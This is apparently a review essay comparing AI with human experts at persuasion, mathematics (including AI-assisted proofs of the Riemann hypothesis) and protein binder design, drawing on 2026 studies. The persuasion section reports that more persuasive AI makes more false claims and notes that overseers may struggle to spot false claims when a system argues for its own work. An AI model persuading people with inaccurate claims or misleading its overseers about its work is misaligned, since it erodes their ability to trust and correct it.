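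Model size has the clearest diminishing returns, since each gain of 1.6 points takes ten times as much computing as the last. At that rate, a further ten points would take about two million times as much. Among commercial models, whose developers train them in different ways, size had no reliable relation to persuasiveness. The large difference between two versions of GPT-4o suggests that better training after the initial stage is a more promising way to increase persuasiveness, but nobody has measured how large an increase is possible.

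Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of everything they tested would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The newer models in the experiments with debaters averaged 13.9 points. The issues and participants differed, so the lower average doesn't prove that progress has slowed, but the newer models made no leap comparable to going from beginner to champion in a game.

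Techdirt expects AI to become more persuasive because its knowledge and speed keep improving. Further gains in speed would add little, since AI already replies in under a second. At 294 words a message, a conversation with six replies contains nearly 1,800 words, which takes an adult around half of the 14 minutes to read. Tripling the number of claims again would mean more than 5,000 words unless each claim were much shorter. The limit may therefore be how much a person can take in. A more capable model can't raise that limit, but it could choose better facts.

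### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of these methods, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, about twice the average.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more accurate model could therefore be just as persuasive if it knew enough true facts. In the experiments with debaters, some AI models were already more accurate than the human persuaders. But listeners couldn't tell accurate claims from false ones, so they gave developers no reason to prefer accuracy. People who oversee AI systems may also struggle to spot false claims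 when a system argues for its own work.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades within months. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted the participants from the debater and canvasser experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 answered.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
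| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero, while AI still led by 1.5 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, AI's lead in donations was no longer detectable.

Studies that followed up sooner found that more of the effect remained. In the study of 707 issues, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a study of voters, about a third remained after some weeks, according to PsyPost. The participants in these studies had a few conversations at most. Someone who talks to the same AI every day might keep more of the effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

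### Speech, trust and opposing AIs

AI's lead may be smaller in spoken conversation. The elite debaters produced 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, and people speak roughly four times as fast. A talking AI would have to slow down enough for people to follow. If AI leads because it produces more words, speech should remove much of that lead. Face-to-face meetings would also let people use expression and presence, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening added nothing.

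In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, in which people argued a case on video. This available comparison with human speakers isn't a fair test of AI against debaters and canvassers, because the chatbots held a conversation, while the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and viewers couldn't ask questions.

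The persuaders in the debater and canvasser experiments were also strangers to their listeners. A doctor or an old friend starts with trust that an unknown chatbot lacks, and may need far fewer than 37 facts to persuade someone.

Participants also heard only one side. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots moved voters towards whichever candidate they were told to promote. If one person heard equally good AI advocates for both sides, the effects might largely cancel out. Each advocate could also supply facts the other left out, which matters because, as AIhub notes, accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

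If opposing effects simply subtracted, an AI whose effect was 4.6 points larger than an elite debater's would shift opinion by only 4.6 points when that debater argued the other side. A large effect in a one-sided conversation therefore doesn't mean a large effect in an election campaign, unless one side has much better AI or reaches many more people. AI companies could also favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

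### The prediction about persuasion

In text conversations between strangers, even the debaters remained less persuasive than AI despite coaching, preparation and money. For conversations of this kind, the experiments contradict the view in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people are already close to the limit of persuasiveness.

Narayanan and Kapoor could explain the tie at equal speed by adding slow typing to the minor human weaknesses they allow for. But speed and volume made a large difference in these experiments, which counts against their view that speed matters in few real-world tasks.

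Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest remains largely untested. Donating £1 is a small sacrifice, a weakness they also saw in an earlier charity test, and signing a petition is an even smaller one. In the petition experiments, AI mainly increased signing among people who already supported the cause, so it seems to have prompted them to act on views they already held.

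An experiment on shopping comes a little closer, because the persuader was serving a sponsor. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people picked a sponsored book after talking to a chatbot that promoted it, versus 22% in a comparison condition. This shows that AI can steer a choice for someone else's benefit. But the sponsored book may have suited the buyer as well as any other, and the experiment didn't test human salespeople, so it can't show whether AI is more persuasive than trained persuaders.

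Researchers could safely test a mild version of the prediction by offering participants a choice between a £2 bonus and a £3 bonus, and having AI systems and experienced salespeople try to talk them into taking the £2. A large AI lead would count against the prediction much more directly than any change of opinion would, although people may resist much harder when their savings or health are at stake.

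## Mathematics: results beyond what people had found

In June 2026, the best AI systems still failed on research problems that mathematicians had solved. By the end of November, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, unproved since 1859, and had settled dozens of other well-known problems. In mathematics, unlike forecasting or persuasion, researchers can sometimes prove how good a solution could possibly be. For a few narrow tasks, they now know how much room for improvement human experts had left.

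### The last useful tests

FrontierMath, a test from Epoch AI, has 300 questions ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that even winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, find hard. To get a human baseline, Epoch held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams, and each team had 4.5 hours to answer 23 of the questions. They could search the internet and write code, but not use AI.

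The average team solved 19% of the questions, and OpenAI's o4-mini model solved 22%. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting every question that at least one team solved. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's "committee of domain experts" seems to be based partly on this 35%, although no single committee achieved it.

The average is probably too low as a human baseline, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. The combined score is too high, because it gives people up to eight attempts at each question and the model only one. The competition also had a larger share of research-level questions than the full test. Adjusting for this raised the two human figures to about 30% and 52%, but the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, nearly double its actual score on the full test. Epoch settled on a human baseline of 30 to 50%, and thought people would do substantially better with more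 time.

Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had predicted 32% by the end of the year. The models are now clearly above Epoch's baseline, but they have so few questions left to get right that the test can hardly measure how far above it they are.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has the same drawback. In 2025, AI systems won gold medals but all failed to solve the sixth problem, usually the hardest. In July 2026, several systems got a perfect score of 42, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026).

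### First Proof

A test called First Proof used problems much closer to real research. Ten mathematicians each contributed a question they had solved but not yet published, so no model could have read the answer. Four AI systems worked without human help, and 30 mathematicians vetted their answers. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported in June that the best system, from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, solved six of the ten. It used three chatbots to check and improve ChatGPT's answers.

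The systems left three of the problems unsolved. Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team said that on some problems the systems needed one more unexpected idea, while on others they had the right outline but couldn't complete the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from the published literature.

Mathematicians were guaranteed to outperform AI on this test because each of the ten problems came from someone who had already solved it. No single mathematician attempted all ten, and a specialist in one field might well have struggled with the other nine. The rules also excluded models that the public couldn't use, such as the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so the test didn't measure what the strongest models could do.

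Some of those stronger models soon produced results. In late July, people announced that two conjectures, one 30 years old and the other 153, were false. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. They came from an internal version of its next model, Astra. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model.

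### Using unsolved problems as a test

Solved open problems are good evidence that a model's ability exceeds people's, but a list of them doesn't show how often the model fails. In a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, a writer guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1 to 5% of the conjectures it tried in the summer.

Epoch AI's test *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of problems that nobody had solved but whose solutions a program can check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 668 rows in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding such a table is very hard, but a computer can check one almost instantly. When the Understanding AI comment appeared, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones.

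On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried, which gave a better idea of the success rate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. It had therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly valued at $100 to $1,000. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

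Specialists had left these problems unsolved, so a 6% success rate isn't poor in the way it would be on an exam. The rate depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chose, so it can't be compared directly with the rate on Epoch's list.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function's zeros are complex numbers, so each has a real and an imaginary part. The conjecture is that the real part is 1/2 for every zero, apart from some well-understood ones. If no zero has a real part above θ, then the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^θ.

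Before October 2026, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. For x = 10²⁴, that limits the error to about 10²¹, or about 5% of the 1.8 × 10²² primes below x. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that such a result had seemed "complete science fiction".

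On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. It reduces the possible error in the same example to about 10¹². *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that this is the best possible control over the error. The exponent can't go below 1/2, because some zeros have that real part.

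Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is therefore the work of an expert and an AI together, and it doesn't show whether Claude could have found it alone. But experts without AI had failed to solve the problem in 167 years, so Claude's part in the proof is strong evidence of ability beyond theirs.

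### What a proof checker does

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note and released it only as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. No expert could have read all that in a reasonable time, but a computer could check it.

To use Lean, someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. Every step must follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result by a fixed rule of logic. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same however long or strange the proof is, and whether or not an expert would have tried the same approach.

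Lean can still accept a proof of the wrong statement. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any whole number above 0. Lean would accept an easy proof, because 4 = 1 + 3, 6 = 1 + 5 and so on, but the original question would remain open.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier. The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Two independent tools had compared the proved statement with Mathlib's, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.

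The checker itself could also be faulty, so volunteers ran the proof through several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. A shorter version, with 76,000 lines instead of 17 million, followed on 25 November and passed Rubinstein's checks too.

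OpenAI's October results were checked less thoroughly. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Even a perfect check establishes only that a theorem is true, not why it is true. On 25 November, the Riemann proof still had no complete explanation for human readers, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

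### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). According to Herbst's *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026), computer scientists had seen this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the more famous P versus NP. P versus NP asks whether a computer that can check an answer quickly can always find one quickly too.

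VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways to turn a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a larger table, the determinant and the permanent both combine every product that takes one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant of a 30 × 30 table in roughly 30³, or 27,000, steps. A well-known method for the permanent takes about 30 × 2³⁰, or 32 billion, steps.

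The new proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the table's size, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰. Leslie Valiant had identified the permanent as the key case in 1979, so AI found the proof for a question people had already posed, within a framework they had already built.

### Counting the solved problems

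djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, put these results in historical perspective by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had a solution from the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the earlier record for a single year was four. At an average of less than one a year, the earlier pace was at least 60 times slower.

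The ranking favours problems with well-known names, and a frequently mentioned problem may not be the most important in its field. Every solution counts equally, whether it settles the Riemann hypothesis or a much smaller problem. Many of the recent solutions came from people working with AI, so the count measures what people and AI can do together.

The pace also cannot last on this list, because at most 68 of the 100 problems are still open. At 32 every six months, AI would solve the rest within about 13 months. Mathematicians had built up this backlog over generations, and AI may have solved the easier problems first. A slower pace could then mean that AI has reached the harder problems rather than stopped improving.

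Counting mentions does avoid the common error of treating an old solution as new. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. But Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of these had been solved years earlier without the list's readers noticing. A solution to one of the most-discussed problems in mathematics is unlikely to go unnoticed like this.

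ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. OpenAI's October results included apparent solutions to 90 of these 500, according to Leech and colleagues. Although the ranking depends on AI models' judgment, these results suggest that AI has not been solving only obscure problems.

djbinder's figures suggest that AI does not mainly find counterexamples, single cases that prove a general claim false. A fast computer might find these by trying a huge number of cases, without much mathematical insight. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21%.

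### Where mathematics has a ceiling

A *proved lower bound* is a proof that no method can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. Once someone finds a method that needs only that many, no AI can find one that needs fewer.

AI has also gone beyond what people had found for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its component frequencies. For a signal of n numbers, the direct method takes about n² operations. Since the 1960s, people have used a method that takes about n log n, and nobody had found a faster one. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that OpenAI released a slightly faster method in October. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the true minimum is about n times the square root of log n, according to *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026). Lean has checked this proof too.

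| Method | Operations | For about a million numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | n² | 1.1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform, 1960s | n log n | 21 million |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | n (log n)^0.9999999999999 | 21 million |
| OpenAI, November 2026, the minimum | n √(log n) | 4.7 million |

The last column assumes n = 2²⁰, uses base-2 logarithms, and ignores constant factors, which could make a new method slower in practice. By this measure, the October method saves much less than one operation on a million numbers, while the November method saves more than three quarters of the operations. The best method people had found was therefore within a factor of about 4.5 of the best possible for a signal of this size, and that factor reaches ten only when n is 2¹⁰⁰.

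The minimum applies to a standard model in which each step adds multiples of two earlier values. A method outside that model might need fewer steps. Within the model, AI found room for improvement in October and eliminated it in November.

Another October result suggests that people had already found a fast method with the best possible guarantee for the Max Cut problem, without knowing it. The problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division can take an extremely long time, but a method from 1995 quickly finds one with at least 87.8% as many links between the groups as the best division has. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless P equals NP, which most experts doubt.

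The fastest possible method for solving 3SUM is still unknown. The problem is to find out whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and many researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered it from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they then simplified and strengthened.

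For a list of a million numbers, the change saves about 1% of the steps, again ignoring constant factors. It would halve the work only for a list of around 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The result matters because it disproves an assumption on which researchers had based many other conclusions. It shows that there is some headroom, but not how much. The lowest possible exponent could be anywhere from 1, since a program has to read the list, to 1.9992.

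Experts have often been wrong about such limits. For example, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed a problem about quantum computers in 2007, and OpenAI's solution was the opposite of what most people in the field expected.

These ceilings apply to methods for particular tasks. The only proved limits on how good a mathematician could be come from logic. Since 1970, for example, mathematicians have known that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Even so, there is an unlimited supply of problems that a better mathematician could solve.

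### Solving problems and understanding them

Some leading mathematicians think the number of solved problems is the wrong measure. In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields medallists accept that AI can solve major outstanding problems but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. If AI companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, solutions may no longer bring that understanding.

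In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis gives an example of what a count of theorems misses. The most innovative part of one of Bessis's papers was two definitions rather than its main theorem, and those definitions later contributed to a 700-page book by other mathematicians.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, argues that mathematicians have always had different aims. Some want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others value problems as a means to understanding. Gowers didn't want to tell the problem-solvers that their attitude was wrong.

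In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, including a classification whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for publishing results, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at it. In *Slow Maths* (2026), Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, similarly criticizes the profession's prizes and its race to publish.

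Doğan's point explains how mathematicians came to use a poor measure, but it doesn't make the measure better. Nguyen's reply is stronger, because people can build on a theorem without knowing every step of its proof. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release already used the result on the zeros of the zeta function. Aaronson also expects mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 solutions would find many new uses for them.

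Only some of the solutions contain new ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in two of the October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". This suggests that AI does well partly because it knows the techniques of every field, while even the best mathematician knows only some of them. But Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found a completely new and bizarre construction in its proof. She also thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI.

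Nobody has a measure of understanding as clear as the number of solved problems. Researchers could give graduate students either an AI's or an expert's explanation of a recent proof, then test whether they could use its ideas on a new problem. That would show whether AI is also ahead at the part of the work the medallists value most.

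## Protein design: gains that must be tested in the laboratory

Proteins are chains of amino acids that carry out most of the functions of living cells. A chain folds into a shape that depends on the order of its amino acids, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Many proteins work by binding (sticking) to one particular molecule, as an antibody sticks to a virus. Enzymes bind molecules and speed up their chemical reactions.

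Predicting a protein's structure means working out its shape from a known sequence of amino acids, a task at which AlphaFold far surpassed people. Protein designers instead start with a job, such as sticking to a virus, and look for a sequence that will do it. With 20 kinds of amino acid, a chain of 80 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible sequences, and hardly any of them would work.

Most of AI's recent discoveries have come in fields where results can be checked fairly quickly, such as mathematics, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. A new protein has to be tested in a laboratory, which takes longer and costs more.

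### What AI is competing with

In protein design, AI competes sometimes with human designers, sometimes with laboratory screening, in which scientists make huge numbers of variants and keep the ones that bind, and sometimes with evolution. Many antibody drugs began in the immune systems of animals that scientists had injected with the target. The Institute for Protein Design's *Teaching AI to build antibodies from scratch* describes full-length antibodies that researchers developed on computers, without immunising animals or screening extensively.

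A system can beat one rival and still be behind another. Several teams had tried and failed to design a protein from scratch that binds TNFα, which drives inflammation. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models produced 150 designs, 12 of which bound it. But older methods had long since produced five approved drugs that block TNFα, including Humira.

Those methods can also leave room for improvement. The cancer drug cetuximab, which began as a mouse antibody, binds a protein called EGFR. In 2024 the testing company Adaptyv Bio held an open competition to design EGFR binders and tested 601 of more than 1,800 entries (*Crowdsourced Protein Design*). The winner used AI to modify cetuximab, and the resulting protein bound EGFR about eight times as strongly as the original in the same format (Cradle's *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity*). No design from scratch did as well, which Cradle took as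 evidence that improving a known binder was still the better strategy (*Optimizing Cetuximab*).

Human designers now use AI tools that are far better than the software they had before. It is much less clear whether an AI agent uses these tools better than a human expert does.

### How designers make and measure a binder

Once the designer has chosen a target protein and a patch on its surface, a typical method has four steps. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* describes one version:

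1. A program called RFdiffusion generates a backbone, the path that the new protein's chain will follow through space.
2. A second program, ProteinMPNN, chooses amino acids that should fold into that path.
3. AlphaFold2 predicts how the new protein and the target would fit together, and the designer discards designs with low-confidence predictions.
4. A laboratory makes the remaining proteins and tests them.

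The popular tool BindCraft combines the first two steps. It starts with a random sequence and repeatedly adjusts it to raise AlphaFold2's confidence score for binding between the two proteins (*Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*).

The *hit rate* is the share of tested designs that bind. If a laboratory tests 30 designs and 9 bind, the hit rate is 30%. The strength of binding is the *dissociation constant*, or KD, the concentration of binder at which half the target molecules have a binder attached. A lower KD means stronger binding. For a binder at concentration C,

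share of target occupied = C / (C + KD)

Concentrations here are in nanomolar (nM), or billionths of a mole per litre. At a concentration of 10 nM, a binder occupies 9% of the target if its KD is 100 nM, 50% if its KD is 10 nM, and 91% if its KD is 1 nM.

### Hit rates before and after AI tools

Before deep learning, designers relied on physics-based software. Generally, fewer than 1% of their designs bound the target, and for some targets fewer than 0.01% did, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. If each design has a 0.1% chance of binding, a laboratory must test about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one binder, compared with only ten if each has a 27% chance.

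BindCraft's developers reported hit rates between 10 and 100%, depending on the target. In July 2025, *Latent-X* (2025) reported hit rates above 90% for small ring-shaped proteins on every target it tested. *BoltzGen* found strong binders for six of nine unfamiliar targets, testing at most 15 designs for each. *SeedProteo* (2025) reported hit rates of 70 to 80% on two targets. By November 2026, 29 of 35 small proteins from the system in *ProteoCraft* (2026) bound the cancer target PD-L1, a rate of 83%.

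Hit rates depend heavily on the target, so these figures don't show steady progress towards 100%. In October 2026, *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* reported a hit rate of only 6.7% against GM2A, a protein involved in a rare inherited disease. That was still better than an earlier attempt, in which 30 designs produced no hits. PD-L1 is also difficult for some methods. When outside researchers used BindCraft to design short amino-acid chains for it, none bound detectably, although the tool worked on other targets (*Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*).

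The definition of a hit also varies. In Anthropic's test of Claude, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. Of those, 194 had a KD below 100 nM, 90 below 10 nM and 42 below 1 nM. If a hit required a KD below 10 nM, the hit rate would have been 7%.

### Claude against open competitions

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports this test. Two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, worked from a 16,000-word protocol on how to run a design project. They chose where on each target to bind, installed open-source design tools, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target within one or two days. Two outside laboratories measured binding without knowing which model had produced each design. Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets with usable results.

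Adaptyv Bio had held open contests on six of these targets and measured the entries with the same test. The table compares Claude's designs with the contest entries that were small proteins designed from scratch.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Contest entries that bound | Statistically clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) | Yes |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) | Yes |
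| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | Yes |
| Nipah G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) | Yes |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) | No |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) | No |

Claude had a higher percentage of hits than any of Adaptyv Bio's competitions, as the company wrote, but chance could easily explain the last two differences.

The four clear leads also have problems. Claude's reading list included the reports or results of the TREM2, RBX1 and Nipah G contests, so Claude could learn from designs that had already worked. It had no such material for latent GDF-8, but that test ran without the usual control proteins. Claude could also use up to 2,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for a single target (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*), and few amateur entrants are likely to have had as much computing time.

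A more serious weakness is that the contest figures average experts' results with beginners'. In Bits to Binders, a different contest, entrants submitted 12,000 designs, and 707, or 6%, succeeded. Teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%, according to *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, so the best team's rate was more than six times the overall rate. If the RBX1 contest had a similar spread, Claude's eightfold lead over the entrants as a whole would be a small lead over the best of them.

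Comparing the strongest binders avoids this problem, because a contest's winner comes from its best team. For RBX1, Adaptyv Bio remade the winning protein and measured it alongside Claude's. The winner had a KD of 45 nM and Claude's best had 3.9 nM, so Claude's bound more than ten times as strongly. Claude's best came from 90 designs, while the winner came from 245. For Nipah G, people found the stronger binder by targeting the protein's stalk, while Claude targeted the head.

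A newer model, Mythos 5.1, had a hit rate of nearly 50% across 12 targets. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that its designs for three of those targets, including Nipah G, bound ten times as strongly as the best contest designs. According to a footnote, the Nipah comparison covers only designs that bind the protein's head. The human design for the stalk bound about as strongly as Claude's best.

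Contests in which people and AI agents worked on the same problem at the same time are harder to find. One was a TREM2 hackathon in San Francisco, where teams could submit up to ten designs each while autonomous agents worked in parallel, according to the organisers' page on Luma. thenote.app's *Claude-Enabled Protein Binder Design Shows Progress, but TREM2 Results Need Context* reports effectively equal hit rates, with 25 hits from 65 designs (38%) for the human designers and 12 from 35 (34%) for the agents. The agents included Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than the ones that later reached 80% on the same target.

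Another comparison gave people and a model the same data. The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics set a task in which participants learn from a few laboratory measurements how a biological sequence affects function, then design better sequences. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field have taken it (*Dyno Therapeutics*). *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview's average score was higher than three quarters of theirs and that the model nearly matched the leading experts. Anthropic later said that in one of its own protein design tests, Mythos 5 matched or beat skilled human operators while working without human help.

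Together, these results put the best agents at about the level of expert designers, and possibly well above it on some targets. Shanehsazzadeh does not claim that an expert with the same tools and budget would have done worse. Claude also failed on problems that others had solved. None of its 90 designs bound MBP, a bacterial protein for which researchers had already designed binders.

### How fast an enzyme can be

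The speed at which molecules drift into an enzyme limits how fast it can work. When the starting material is scarce,

reactions per second for each enzyme molecule = efficiency × concentration of starting material

Chemists usually put the *diffusion limit* on efficiency at 10⁸ to 10⁹ litres per mole per second. At a substrate concentration of 1,000 nM, an enzyme at the top of this range would convert 1,000 molecules a second. A typical natural enzyme, with an efficiency of about 10⁵, would convert one every ten seconds. A few natural enzymes, such as the one that clears a signalling chemical from the gaps between nerve cells, are already close to the limit, so AI could not make them much more efficient.

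By 2025, the best enzymes designed from scratch reached roughly 10⁵ to 10⁶, at least a hundred times below the limit. Designed enzymes may be improving quickly. In October 2026, the Institute for Protein Design and Nvidia released RFD4-Proteina, a model that succeeded five to ten times as often as earlier ones in computer tests. One researcher used it to design a pesticide-degrading enzyme in a few days, and the enzyme worked many times better than an earlier version that had taken months (UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026)).

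Efficiency is also only one measure of an enzyme. In a factory tank full of starting material, an enzyme meets its next molecule almost immediately, so the speed of the chemical step limits the overall rate. The enzyme may also need to survive heat or solvents. Nobody has a formula for the best possible enzyme under all these conditions.

### When stronger binding stops helping

Increasing a binder's affinity stops being useful well before it reaches the physical limit. At a binder concentration of 10 nM, lowering the KD from 10 to 1 nM raises the occupied share of the target from 50 to 91%. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 nM adds only 8 percentage points, and the next tenfold improvement adds less than one.

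Very strong binders also stay attached longer than is useful. How long a binder stays attached depends on its KD and on how quickly it attaches. At a typical speed of attachment, half of the bound pairs separate within about 12 minutes if the KD is 1 nM, two hours if it is 0.1 nM, and eight days if it is 0.001 nM. If the body replaces the target protein every few hours, a binder that stays attached for eight days is no better than one that stays attached for a day.

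Stronger binding can do harm. In CAR-T therapy, doctors give patients immune cells with an added receptor that recognises cancer. An earlier version of *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* explains that the receptor has to bind strongly enough to find the cancer but not so strongly that it exhausts the immune cell. Bits to Binders therefore judged designs by whether they made immune cells multiply, rather than by their KD.

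Measurements have limits too. Adaptyv Bio's test can't distinguish KDs below about 0.1 nM. The other laboratory in the Claude study watched each binder for ten minutes to measure how quickly it detached. If pairs attach at the same typical speed, only about 6% of those with a KD of 0.1 nM would separate in that time, and 0.6% of those with a KD of 0.01 nM, which is very hard to measure. Six of Claude's TREM2 designs and the best design from a rival automated system were below the test's limit, so nobody can tell which is strongest. Small differences are unreliable even for weaker binders. The winning RBX1 protein measured 26 nM in the contest and 45 nM in the later test.

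### From a binder to a medicine

As of August 2026, no protein drug that AI had designed from scratch was on the market, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic用Claude从头设计蛋白质，命中率22%-35%远超行业水平* (2026). Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years on average and costs one to two billion dollars. If a drug takes 12 years and finding a good binder takes one of those years, an AI that found the binder in a day would still leave 11 years of work.

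After showing that a protein binds its target, developers still have to show that they can manufacture it, that it stays stable, that it has the right effect in living cells, and that it is safe and effective in animals and then people. Adaptyv Bio describes each step as harder than the last. Many of the results with high hit rates cover only the early steps. For example, nobody tested whether Claude's binders affected their targets' activity, and Nature noted that BoltzGen's developers had not tested their small antibodies in disease models.

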